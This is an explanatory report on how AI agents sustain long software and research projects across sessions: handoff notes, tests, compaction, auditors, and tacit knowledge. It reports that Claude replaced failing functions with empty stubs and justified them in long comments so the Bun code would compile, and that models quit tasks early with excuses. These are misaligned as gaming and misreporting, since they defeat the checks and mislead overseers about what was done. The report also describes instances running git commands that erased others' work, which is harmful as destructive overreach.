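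The design was more coherent than one might expect from 16 workers with no coordinator. In a review published by Modular, Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, found that the project maintained its architecture across subsystems as well as within single functions. He also found the design "LLVM-like", as he expected from a model trained on decades of compiler engineering. The instances therefore agreed partly because they shared weights that already contained a standard way to build a compiler. Shared weights would help less on a project with an unfamiliar design.

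The project's introductory file, *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, describes the human role as writing test cases for Claude to pass, without ever debugging alongside it. Carlini writes that he also specified parts of the design, including an internal representation of programs suited to repeated rounds of optimisation. He watched for recurring mistakes throughout and wrote new tests to catch them.

### A cosmology program built in sequence

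In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, applied the approach to a program that researchers could use, a differentiable Boltzmann solver. Boltzmann solvers predict the statistical properties of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, by following light, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through the early universe. Cosmologists already have good solvers, such as CLASS, but a differentiable one also calculates how its predictions change when its inputs change, which makes it much faster to fit a theory to telescope data. Specialist groups had built differentiable solvers with some of CLASS's features, typically over months or years, whereas Mishra-Sharma knew the field only in outline.

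The plan was in the instruction file, CLAUDE.md. The goal was a fully differentiable program that had all of CLASS's features and agreed with CLASS to within 0.1 per cent on the main scientific outputs. That is roughly how closely CLASS agrees with CAMB, the other standard solver. Mishra-Sharma worked out the plan in conversation with Claude, and Claude could edit the file as the work went on. Claude had more freedom here than the instances in Anthropic's 2025 routine, which could edit the feature list only to mark whether each feature passed.

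A second file, CHANGELOG.md, served as lab notes. Mishra-Sharma recommends using such a file to record the current status, completed tasks, accuracy at key points, known limitations, and failed approaches with the reasons they failed. His sample entry records that the project switched from one numerical method, Tsit5, to another, Kvaerno5, because one set of equations was too "stiff" for Tsit5, which would have needed impractically small steps. Without an entry like this, later sessions would try Tsit5 again.

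An earlier version of Anthropic's post *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends having each new session read the current status and next steps before it writes any code. It also describes how collaborators can redirect a session without interrupting it by putting new instructions in a shared file. The harness checks that file from time to time and adds any new text to the model's context.

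Mishra-Sharma mostly followed progress by reading the commits, sometimes on his phone. Models of the time sometimes stopped before finishing a long task and output excuses, such as that it was getting late. To counter this, he suggests a "Ralph loop", which sends the model back to work each time it reports that it has finished and asks whether it really has, up to 20 times in his example.

In a few days, Claude brought the solver to within 1 per cent of CLASS across various outputs, which is impressive for the time spent but short of the 0.1 per cent in the plan. Mishra-Sharma says the solver isn't ready for production use because its agreement with CLASS isn't good enough in some conditions.

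The tests had gaps even though the oracle was good. For a while, Claude compared its program with CLASS for only one set of cosmological parameters, so errors at other values could go unnoticed. Claude also confused different conventions for writing the equations and spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted immediately. Comparing with CLASS could reveal a wrong number, but somebody had to choose which numbers to compare and work out the cause of any difference.

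#### Why one worker at a time

Mishra-Sharma chose not to divide the solver among many instances because each stage of the calculation depends on the one before. A small error in modelling how the first atoms formed changes the predicted moment when light began to travel freely, which in turn changes how much fine detail survives in the afterglow. One early mistake can therefore make several outputs wrong. Sixteen instances, each starting from a different wrong output, might all end up working on the same bug, much as they did with the kernel.

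GCC could supply correct versions of most kernel files, which isolated the faulty ones. CLASS can supply correct values for the solver's intermediate stages, and a worker can check the solver's output against them stage by stage to find where the error enters. This is easiest for someone who follows the calculation from beginning to end and knows the physics. Mishra-Sharma thinks a single agent that starts helpers when needed may suit the job better than parallel agents, but he didn't try the parallel arrangement.

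A project can use one worker at a time without using one persistent agent. According to the earlier version of the post, the agent didn't run continuously and was restarted several times. The solver needed its steps done in order, and restarted sessions with a good changelog could do that. An unbroken session might still have avoided some of the wasted hours.

### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how its creator translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026, using up to 64 instances of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at once. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025. The original code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner wanted to switch because Bun kept having memory bugs, many of which Rust's compiler rejects before a program can run.

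Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide called PORTING.md. Claude instances then went through every data structure in the code and recorded how long each piece of memory had to remain valid in a table called LIFETIMES.tsv. Other instances reviewed both files, and Sumner read them too. After these reviews, he tried the method on three of the 1,448 files.

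The full run went wrong within about two minutes because the instances shared one working copy and some used git commands that set aside or erased everyone's unsaved changes. Carlini had avoided this by giving each instance its own copy. Bun's repository was too large to copy 64 times, so Sumner banned the dangerous commands and divided the instances among four working copies. On a larger scale, Anthropic reports that version control became the company's biggest development bottleneck as the number of merges per day grew more than tenfold.

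After the first translation, none of the code worked. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which Sumner grouped by section of the code and used as a task list, so the work had direction without a plan for each repair. One Claude instance fixed a batch, two reviewed the changes, and another applied the corrections. But when told to get every section to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

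Starting with no memory was an advantage in this review system. A reviewing instance saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner thinks the instance that wrote the code is biased towards getting it accepted. His reviewers caught bugs in code that had compiled cleanly, including one that would have freed the same block of memory twice. A single continuous agent reviewing its own work would bring its earlier reasoning to the review unless the harness hid it.

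The last step was to run Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks. The tests are in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six supported platforms and he had confirmed that none were being skipped. The port took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

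Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before and then broke) that even this suite missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One came from a temporary value that was left with a note for later sessions. The Zig version stored file names in blocks of 2,048, but the port used blocks of 64, with a comment explaining that a later phase would supply the real value. The temporary value was still there after the merge, which cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. The comment was accurate and in the right place, but the temporary value didn't make any test fail, so apparently nothing prompted an instance to go back and replace it.

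Claude Code has run on the Rust port since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. Sumner supervised the instances for most of the 11 days, reading their output and, when he saw a recurring fault, changing the instructions that had produced it.

### Notes, tests and the human specification

Nobody reran these projects without the notes or with weaker tests, so the relative importance of notes and tests is partly guesswork. The kernel stall comes closest to an experiment. In Carlini's account, the instances already had progress files and task claims when they got stuck, and a better test got them moving again. Bun's temporary value is further evidence, since an accurate note had no effect without a check to enforce it. The tests probably did more than the notes to keep a large piece of software on course.

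Agents still needed notes to learn why earlier sessions had made their choices. A failing test can show that the cosmology program is inaccurate, but not that an earlier session tried Tsit5 or why that method failed. Notes also shorten the start of each session, which matters across 2,000 sessions. In the Bun port, the guide and the table of memory lifetimes worked more like a specification, because they set out in advance how to make thousands of separate decisions.

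The human specification mattered most at the start. All four projects set out to copy or closely match something that already existed: the claude.ai website, GCC, CLASS and the Zig version of Bun. Having an existing target gave Carlini, Mishra-Sharma and Sumner their test oracles. It also set the goals in advance, so no instance had to decide whether a C compiler was worth building or whether 0.1 per cent was the right standard.

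These projects are therefore good evidence that a series of short sessions can preserve results and keep to a direction for days or weeks without a persistent agent. They are much weaker evidence that instances working this way can notice when the direction should change, because the goal stayed fixed and people made most of the larger changes to the method. In the invented study of 300 sessions, no existing program could have shown an instance after session 180 that the question itself needed to change.

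## What does each handoff cost, and does one continuous session do better?

Between September and November 2018, the nonprofit research lab Ought asked 103 programmers to solve problems in relay. Each worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone new to the problem. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need an insight and a working program. Ought wanted to learn whether people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into pieces that a newcomer can finish without understanding the whole.

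The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

| Problem | Relay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All four solved problems together | 240 minutes | Solved; one person alone would have needed an estimated 141 minutes |
| Prize Strings (one of the four) | 3 attempts | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 people | Significant progress, no solution |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 attempts | Answer wrong by about 0.00000001 |
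| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 people | Substantial progress, no solution |

On the problems it solved, the relay took about 70 per cent longer than the estimate for one person. That figure excludes the 36 problems it failed to solve. In the longest relay, one line of the program wrongly set a number's first digit to "False". The mistake was still there after 41 turns, or nearly seven hours, and the organisers think it probably contributed to the failure. A player with ten minutes to understand a large program has little chance of finding one faulty line in it.

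One player later described opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading the problem and the notes sometimes took the whole ten minutes. That player made the most progress when the notes included a small job that required no understanding of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Other players marked up the notes to show newcomers what they could skip, and some spent their turns tidying them.

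Ought's organisers warned against concluding much from this. They made no rigorous comparison with solo work, and the players had no practice at working in relay. The 48 hours amounted to only 288 turns, or about seven per problem. The organisers had expected a problem to take one person 20 to 90 minutes, so many relays probably stopped too early to be informative. The choice of problems, the mix of players or the software may also have hurt the results.

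### The cost of reading in

The players' complaint about long notes can be put as a formula. If a session has a budget *B* and spends *r* of it catching up, the useful share is

1 − *r*/*B*.

A job that needs *W* minutes of useful work then takes *W*/(*B* − *r*) sessions. For a job that needs an hour of useful work in ten-minute sessions, the cost rises slowly at first and then very fast:

| Catching up (*r*) | Useful share | Sessions | Total time |
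|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 6 | 60 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 60% | 10 | 100 minutes |
| 9 minutes | 10% | 60 | 600 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 0% | The work stops | – |

The figures for Ought's solved problems fit *r* = 4 quite well. If all the extra time went on catching up, the useful share was 141/240, or 59 per cent, which means about four minutes of reading per turn. This is only a rough guide, because some of the extra time must have gone on mistakes and repeated work.

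In practice, the reading time *r* grows because every session adds to the notes. Suppose it starts at four minutes and increases by 15 seconds each turn. After 24 turns, reading takes up the whole ten-minute session, and the players have done a total of 75 minutes of useful work. They will never solve a problem that needs 90 minutes unless somebody shortens the notes or separates out a piece that a newcomer can do without reading them.

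For a model, *B* and *r* are better measured in tokens than in minutes. A 50,000-token record, about 75 pages, would take a person hours to read, but a model can process it quickly, using only 5 per cent of a million-token window. The point at which work stops is therefore much further away, though notes that grow with every session will eventually fill any window. Fast reading also can't recover anything that nobody wrote down, and a successor may still have to open files and rerun tests before it can rely on the record.

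KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured the extra work a handoff creates for coding agents. They had the model Qwen start 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check the fix. They interrupted it after its first edit, after its first test result or after its first edit following a failed test, which gave 181 half-finished repositories. A new instance then took over each repository four times, each time with different information about the earlier work. The table gives the medians for runs in which Qwen also did the takeover. An event is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

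| What the successor received | Events | Prompt tokens in total | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Repository and full log | 41 | 811,000 | 52.5% |
| Repository and free-form summary | 53 | 602,000 | 51.4% |
| Repository and structured notes | 55 | 660,000 | 50.8% |

Qwen's original runs had a median of 107 events, so a successor with only the files did nearly as much work as an instance starting from nothing. Adding notes roughly halved the successor's work. Notes helped most after a failed test, because the files can't show which test failed or why the code then changed.

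The effect on success was smaller. For Qwen, the gains from either kind of notes could be due to chance. For Devstral, a weaker successor on these tasks, notes raised the share of solved tasks from 34 per cent to about 44 per cent. A third of the repositories already contained a working repair at handoff, which inflates all these success rates. When the repository still needed a repair, successors with only the repository finished 14 to 24 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model, and the best form of handoff raised this to 24 to 28 per cent.

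All three successors were small open-weight models, and KC and Budathoki chose tasks that would take an engineer up to four hours. The experiment doesn't show how often the first instance would have succeeded without interruption, but it is good evidence that handing over a repository without notes is inefficient. The full log was often the most helpful form, but it made the successor's first prompt about nine times as long as notes did, and a log of three months' work would not fit in any context window.

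### Compaction, resets and stored logs

A continuous session avoids the reading a new session must do to catch up, but only until its context window fills. After that, the harness can continue in three main ways, or combine them.

| Method | What the model sees next | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary in place of the older text, usually followed by the latest exchanges | Any detail the summary leaves out, unless the harness also stores the original |
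| Context reset | An empty window and a handoff file | The whole conversation, except what the handoff file contains |
| Stored event log | Whichever parts of the log the harness or the model fetches | No recorded event, but an event that nobody fetches can't affect the next step |

Compaction and resets can both lose facts, but compaction can also leave a session's habits in place. According to Anthropic's March 2026 account of its coding harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up too soon. Compaction kept the model in the same conversation, in shortened form, so the habit could persist. A reset gave it a clean start, but each one added delay, token use and complexity to the harness. With Opus 4.5, the engineer dropped the resets and ran each agent as one continuous session for the whole build, with automatic compaction.

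That result shows that resets compensated for one model's weakness, and a harness may not need them for the next model. It is weaker evidence that continuous sessions are enough by themselves. A few months earlier, Anthropic's engineers had found that Opus 4.5 with compaction alone tended to run out of context halfway through a feature. The March harness gave the same model a full specification, one feature to build at a time and a separate agent that tested the result, and the agents communicated through files. Anthropic reports no run that differed only in whether it used resets, so the specification and the testing may explain most of the success.

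Anthropic's Managed Agents (2026) takes the third approach. In its first version, the harness, the log and the workspace shared one container, and if the container failed, the session was lost. The engineers then moved the log out of the container, and the harness now adds each event to it as it happens. Because the harness stores nothing itself, the service can replace it. The workspace is also replaceable, because the harness treats a failed container as a failed tool call and Claude can request a new one.

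The log also lets the model recover text that has left its window. The harness can fetch a chosen stretch of events, such as those just before a particular action, and rearrange them before Claude sees them. Anthropic says it keeps everything because nobody can reliably predict which details a later step will need. In the invented study, an instance that repairs the data-loading fault in session 95 could read what actually happened when the runs collapsed in session 40, but it would still need a reason to look there. Anthropic's figures for the new design measure speed (the median wait for the first word of a response fell by about 60 per cent), so they don't show whether access to the log improves the work.

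*AgentBaton* (2026) moved tasks from one model to another 30 or 75 per cent of the way through. The second model received either the whole earlier context in its window or a log file of it. When a cheaper model handed over to a stronger one, the log file generally gave equal or better accuracy, and in most cases it cost much less. When GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3 handed over to a cheaper model, the cheaper model usually did better with the whole context in its window. This suggests that a strong model can find what it needs in a log, whereas a weaker one may benefit from having the full context in its window.

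### Why a compacted session is a chain of handoffs

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, describe compaction as a recurrence. Leaving out the fixed instructions and the latest exchange, which the harness keeps word for word, the new summary *M*ₜ is

*M*ₜ = *C*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *H*ₜ),

where *C* is the model that writes the summary, *M*ₜ₋₁ is the previous summary and *H*ₜ is everything since then. The agent after the tenth compaction depends on nine rounds of earlier summarising for anything that happened at the start. The same conversation continues, but the instance is in much the same position as a relay player reading notes about notes.

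The number of handoffs in a "continuous" session depends on when the harness is set to compact. The invented study produces 60 million tokens, so a harness that compacts only when a million-token window is full would do so about 60 times. According to *Slipstream* (2026), Anthropic recommends compacting complex tasks at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, because performance falls long before the window is full. At 100,000 tokens, the single continuous agent would compact about 600 times, about twice the number of handoffs between 300 separate sessions.

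Min and Chen tested what compaction does to an agent in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for tasks such as sending messages and making payments. An agent using GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, succeeded in 84.1 per cent of attempts with its full history and 76.8 per cent when a widely used method summarised that history. The share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell further, from 78.6 to 64.3 per cent. The tasks were short enough to fit easily into a modern context window, so the comparison isolates the damage from summarising.

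Much of the damage came from what the summaries added. Most of the 29 summarising prompts that Min and Chen collected from agent systems ask for decisions or next steps as well as facts. The model writing the summary therefore has to plan, and the agent that reads it can't tell the model's guesses from what happened. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary contained a reminder to send the film list, and the agent sent the whole list instead of just those titles. In a separate set of runs, 29 of 35 failures began when the agent carried out a specific entry in a summary, and 25 of those entries were unsupported or contradicted by earlier tool outputs.

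Only about a fifth of the unsupported plans reappeared in the next summary, but each summary still contained around four, so the summarising model must have kept inventing new ones. Deleting entries that had no source in the earlier outputs or the previous summary raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 per cent. A handoff file could contain the same kind of guess, since a model usually writes that too.

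Details also go missing. In *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) studied 590 points in AppWorld runs where a harness had replaced the agent's history with a summary. They resumed the agent from each point several times with its full history and several times with the summary. At 344 of these points, the agent made more errors or repeated more earlier calls in its next three actions with the summary than with the full history. In one run, the agent was going through a list of payment requests. All five replays with the full history continued without an error. Of the five with the summary, four tried to use stored variables that no longer existed and then fetched the first page of requests again, and the fifth reread a list of functions it had already seen.

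The average harm was small, about one extra error or repeat for every three compactions, and some of the 344 cases are probably noise because each comparison used only a few replays. The context window was also very small, at 4,096 tokens. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) similarly found frequent mild harm, with severe harm at only a few points. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could hardly predict harmful compactions from the agent's recent behaviour. A rule that blocked a fifth of all compactions prevented about a quarter of the harmful ones, compared with a fifth for random blocking.

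Short tasks may understate the problem. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that success fell much more sharply on tasks that needed longer runs, even though the agent could look up the lost information again in the apps. In research, looking something up again may mean repeating an experiment. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors in a summary cannot be detected from the shortened context alone, so an agent may not realise that it needs to look something up again.

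### Mistakes that stay in the window

Keeping the full history has a cost of its own, because the history includes every mistake. Some loss of reliability would occur even if past mistakes had no influence. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one error spoils the task, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. It has an even chance of getting through about

ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

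steps, which is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that matched common words to numbers. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step. When the models could not think before answering, even the best one, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

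Longer text and accumulated errors could each explain the decline, so the experimenters separated them by rewriting the model's earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level for the smaller models but nearly perfect for the largest. Accuracy fell as the experimenters put more errors into the earlier answers. The scoring counted only whether the model updated its total correctly, so a wrong total from an earlier turn couldn't make the next answer wrong. The models apparently continued the pattern of mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this. Asking a model to check its answers didn't fully fix the problem, but removing the earlier history helped.

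This is a weaker argument for fresh sessions than it looks, because Qwen3 models trained to think before they answer kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most coding and research agents now use such models. The model in the test also had no reason to rely on its earlier mistakes once it had done the new lookup and addition, whereas in research, later choices depend on earlier interpretations. If an instance in session 40 blames the learning rate for the collapsed runs, every later experiment that avoids high learning rates rests on that explanation. If that explanation is wrong, neither careful thought about the next step nor a fresh session that reads it in the notes will necessarily reveal the mistake.

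### Fresh sessions with an auditor

One way to keep such errors out of the record is to have a separate agent check the work before it is recorded. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), built at Alibaba, does this with a loop called manage, execute, audit. A manager chooses one subtask and defines what counts as completing it. An executor does the subtask in a fresh context. An auditor, which can inspect the files and applications but not change them, then checks what the executor actually did. The manager updates the project's state from the audit, and the harness discards the executor's history.

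The manager can't see the applications or open the files, so it directs the project entirely from written records: the original task, its own list of requirements and results, and the audit reports. It marks each item on the list as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted, and it needs more than the executor's claim to have finished before it marks an item completed.

The clearest comparison used WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine graphical programs with the command line. Qwen 3.7-Plus passed 51.8 per cent of them in an ordinary Claude Code session that kept growing, and 80.7 per cent in the new loop, which also used Claude Code as the executor. In one task, the continuous session identified a dialog box as unresponsive but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. In the new loop, the manager recorded the failure and what evidence was still missing, and later executors collected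 that evidence in other ways.

The success rate rose from 69.7 to 77.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses only the command line, and from 2.8 to 8.3 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a set of desktop tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The OSWorld comparison is less fair because the baseline agent could take only one screen action at a time, while the new arrangement could also use the command line. Results got worse on some short analytical tasks. An auditor that can catch wrong answers still can't give the model an ability it lacks.

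The loop's effect on token use varied with the model. On 17 game-related tasks, it raised Qwen's token use from 10.7 million to 34.3 million per task and its mean score from 0.52 to 0.73. Claude Opus 4.7 used about a third fewer tokens with the loop, and its mean score rose from 0.68 to 0.81. A stronger model probably needs fewer repeated attempts, so starting afresh doesn't have to use more tokens overall.

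These results are evidence against one unbroken session being generally best, but they don't show that the fresh contexts caused the gains. Ma and colleagues introduced fresh contexts, a separate record and an independent auditor together, and report no version that used only one of them. The auditor alone used between 19 and 38 per cent of the tokens. A continuous session with a good auditor might have gained nearly as much. Anthropic's March 2026 harness used roughly that design, pairing a continuous session with a separate tester.

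### Is the loss in the agent or in the notes?

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separated these causes with 56 small text-based worlds. Each world has hidden rules, such as which dial settings a pair of lamps requires, and an agent plays it in short "lives" worth up to five marks each. Starting positions change between lives, so only knowledge of the rules carries over. An agent that knows nothing almost always fails, but one that reads a 300-character statement of the rules almost always succeeds. Since agents can use the rules once they have them, a bad score means that the agent didn't know them.

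In one setup, a single agent played eight lives in a row and kept its full history. In the other, a relay, eight agents played one life each, and each wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models did worse in the relay. For most of them, the eighth relay agent did about as well as the single agent had after four lives, so the relay wasted about half the experience.

Two further arrangements show where the loss occurs. The table gives average marks in the last four lives for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, on the ten worlds where it lost most.

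| Arrangement | Marks out of 5 |
|---|---|
| New agent each life; each note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| New agent each life; each note written from the full record | 3.47 |
| New agent each life; no notes, but each agent reads the full record | 4.29 |
| One agent throughout | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent made no measurable difference as long as the new one could read the full record, though the comparison covers only ten worlds and the true difference could be about half a mark either way. The result for gpt-5.6-terra was similar, and fresh instances of gpt-6-astra did slightly better than the agent that had continued through all the earlier lives. Compressing the full record into 300 characters lowered gpt-6.1-sol's score by 0.82 marks. Writing each note from the previous note instead of the full record lowered it by a further 1.82 marks, or 70 per cent of the total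 loss.

This is the most direct evidence on whether a long project needs the same agent throughout, and it suggests that the agent can change as long as the history is kept. One continuous session does better than a relay while its full history fits in the window. Once the harness starts to summarise earlier summaries, the session has the same weakness as the relay. A fresh session that can read the original evidence may then do better than a continuous one that can't.

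Better instructions to the writer hardly helped. Liu tried asking the writer to revise the inherited note and to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. With the ledger, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.57, slightly less than with the plain request. Its score rose to 3.83 when the limit was raised to 1,500 characters, probably because the note then had room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

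The loss also depended on how hard the world was. A relay lost almost nothing in worlds that the continuous agent solved within two lives, but about one mark in worlds that the agent needed more than four lives to solve or never solved. Once a note stated a rule correctly, the next note nearly always kept it, whereas a rule missing from one note appeared in the next only about one time in seven. Notes are therefore good at preserving conclusions but poor at helping a series of workers reach them. Carlini's compiler and the other coding projects mostly needed to preserve conclusions, because their tests showed at once whether a change worked. A research project also needs help reaching them.

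People may be better at handing over what they learn. Liu borrowed the design from a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of eight people learned unfamiliar video games about as quickly as individuals who could play without limit. But knowledge of Liu's worlds is probably harder to pass on, because the layout changes each time and many of the rules take more than one life to work out. The worlds are also artificial, and 300 characters is far less than a real progress file holds. The causes of the loss could well rank in the same order in real projects, though the size of the loss may differ.

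Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the context window and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. In a study of 60 million tokens, no writer could read the whole record, so an instance would have to search for the relevant parts, which Liu didn't test. An append-only log or a repository's history would at least give it something to search. Suppose the runs in session 40 always collapsed just after the program opened the same data file, but the instance saw no significance in this and noted only that high learning rates are unstable. An instance that repairs the loading code in session 95 can find the coincidence and reconsider the explanation if the raw output survives. If only the note survives, instances in the next 260 sessions will rely on the wrong explanation.

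## Is there research knowledge that notes cannot carry?

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly build an understanding of the program, which he called a *theory*, and that the code and documents are secondary. He thought nobody could restore this understanding from the documents once the people who had it left. If the same is true of AI models, a study that starts a new instance 300 times loses its most important product each time.

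### Naur's two compiler teams

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. According to *Programming as Theory Building: A Summary*, an online guide to the paper, a theory is knowledge that lets people do something and also explain and justify what they do. A programmer with the theory of a program knows why each part is the way it is and how best to change it when requirements change.

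Naur's main example is a compiler. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language and run it on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and the chance to ask group A for advice. Group A found that several of group B's major proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had, even though the documentation discussed them at length. Group B instead planned patches to the compiler that, in Naur's words, "effectively destroyed its power and simplicity". Group A's members saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

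Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless. Naur concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from documents alone is strictly impossible, and that a new team may do better to discard the code and start again.

Group B's documents already contained the information it needed, but its programmers didn't see which passages applied to their problem, so longer documents probably wouldn't have helped. However, this is one anecdote, and group A's members may simply have been better at designing compilers.

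### The laser that nobody could build from papers

The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar problem in physics. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he interviewed scientists at British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser first built in Canada. Descriptions of the laser were in print, but no laboratory he studied got one working from written accounts alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had a working laser, though such contact didn't guarantee success.

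Collins attributed this to *tacit knowledge*, which people have and use but don't, or can't, write down. Some of it is easy to write down once somebody realises it matters. In later work, Collins gives the example of a wire in the laser that had to be short. Early builders who happened to use a short wire didn't know its length was important, so they had no reason to mention it.

This kind of omission is less dangerous in research done entirely on computers. A repository can store the exact code, settings and software versions of every run, including details nobody thought important, whereas a physics laboratory has no equivalent record of all its wires. If session 12 of the invented study succeeded because of an unnoticed setting, session 180 can still find that setting in the files.

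### When a colleague dies

Economists have used unexpected deaths to estimate what researchers lose when a colleague dies but the published work remains. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) compared the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly with the collaborators of similar scientists who had not died. After a death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover. The loss depended more on whether a collaborator and the scientist who died had worked on related ideas than on whether they had worked in the same place.

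Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) conducted a similar study of inventors in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, using United States tax and patent records. Eight years after an inventor's early death, co-inventors earned about 4 per cent less than comparable people whose collaborators had survived. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was about 15 per cent lower. Most of the effect came from close-knit teams, and collaborations seemed to become more valuable as people gained experience working together.

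These designs are good because the deaths had little to do with how the survivors' work was going. The losses show that papers and patents don't fully replace a colleague, but it's unclear how much of the lost knowledge better notes could have preserved, because the survivors also lost their colleague's skills, contacts and future ideas.

### Why a new instance differs from a new colleague

Most of those losses don't occur between sessions 95 and 96. The new instance has the same weights, so it can program, do statistics and design experiments just as well as the last one. It lacks only what its predecessor worked out about this project, whereas group B's programmers also had different training and experience from group A's.

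That understanding also came entirely from the weights and the context window. A harness that saved everything in the window could load it into a new instance, which would then be in practically the same position as the old one. No team can do this with a dead colleague's notebooks. So, strictly speaking, Naur's claim that documents can't restore a theory is false for such a model if the document is the complete transcript. Liu's relay experiment is consistent with this, since new agents that read the full record did about as well as one that had continued throughout.

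However, using the complete transcript is rarely practical. Some providers hide or encrypt part of the model's reasoning, so a customer may not be able to save all of it in usable form. The invented study's full record is also too long for any context window, so a new instance would rely mostly on notes and searches. Like group B, it could have access to the right passage but not realise that it applied.

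### Does long research need learning in the weights?

A person who has worked on a problem for three months doesn't need to reread all their notes each morning, because the work has changed their brain. Some writers think AI will need an equivalent, usually called *continual learning*, in which a model keeps improving from its own experience after its main training. In the strong version of this idea, the experience changes the model's weights.

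In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are useful at work largely because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next. He argued that nobody could play well just from reading the instructions, however good they became. Patel granted that a model can learn a user's preferences during a session, but said it loses that understanding when the session ends. He doubted that a written summary would preserve it reliably outside fields such as software. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work.

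The saxophone analogy exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the students are all beginners, while every new instance already has the skills it learned in training. A new instance is more like an expert player who doesn't know which piece the band is rehearsing, and notes can help with that. Patel's argument is stronger for skills that develop during the project, such as recognising from the shape of a graph that a training run is about to collapse.

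More generally, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, accepts that a context window can hold new facts but doubts that it can replace weight changes when a researcher has to build new ideas on other new ideas. A physicist learns calculus once and then thinks with it, whereas a model with fixed weights would have to relearn each new idea from text in every session. The stack of ideas might eventually become too large to use, even if the text still fitted in the window.

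The opposing view is that a project lasting a few months seldom needs so many layers of new concepts. Its researchers mostly combine concepts the model learned in training, and a million-token window holds about 1,500 pages of new material. Developers also regularly release retrained models, which can absorb the wider field's newer publications. If a better model arrives halfway through a project, it can read the existing notes. Changes to the old model's weights would not carry over, so the team would have to train the new model on the project again.

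The two views predict different results:

| Test | If research needs learning in the weights | If notes, long windows and retraining suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Performance as the record grows | Levels off once the notes contain the easy facts | Keeps rising if the notes are well organised |
| A stronger model with the same notes | Still falls well short of an experienced researcher | Closes most of the gap |
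| The same model, further trained on the project record | Clearly beats the version that reads notes | Has little advantage |
| Where the worst failures occur | Projects with many new, connected ideas | Projects with wrong, outdated or badly indexed notes |

Training the model further on the project record would be the most direct test. The experiments below vary the notes but not the model's weights, so they mainly test the other predictions.

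### Instruction files in code repositories

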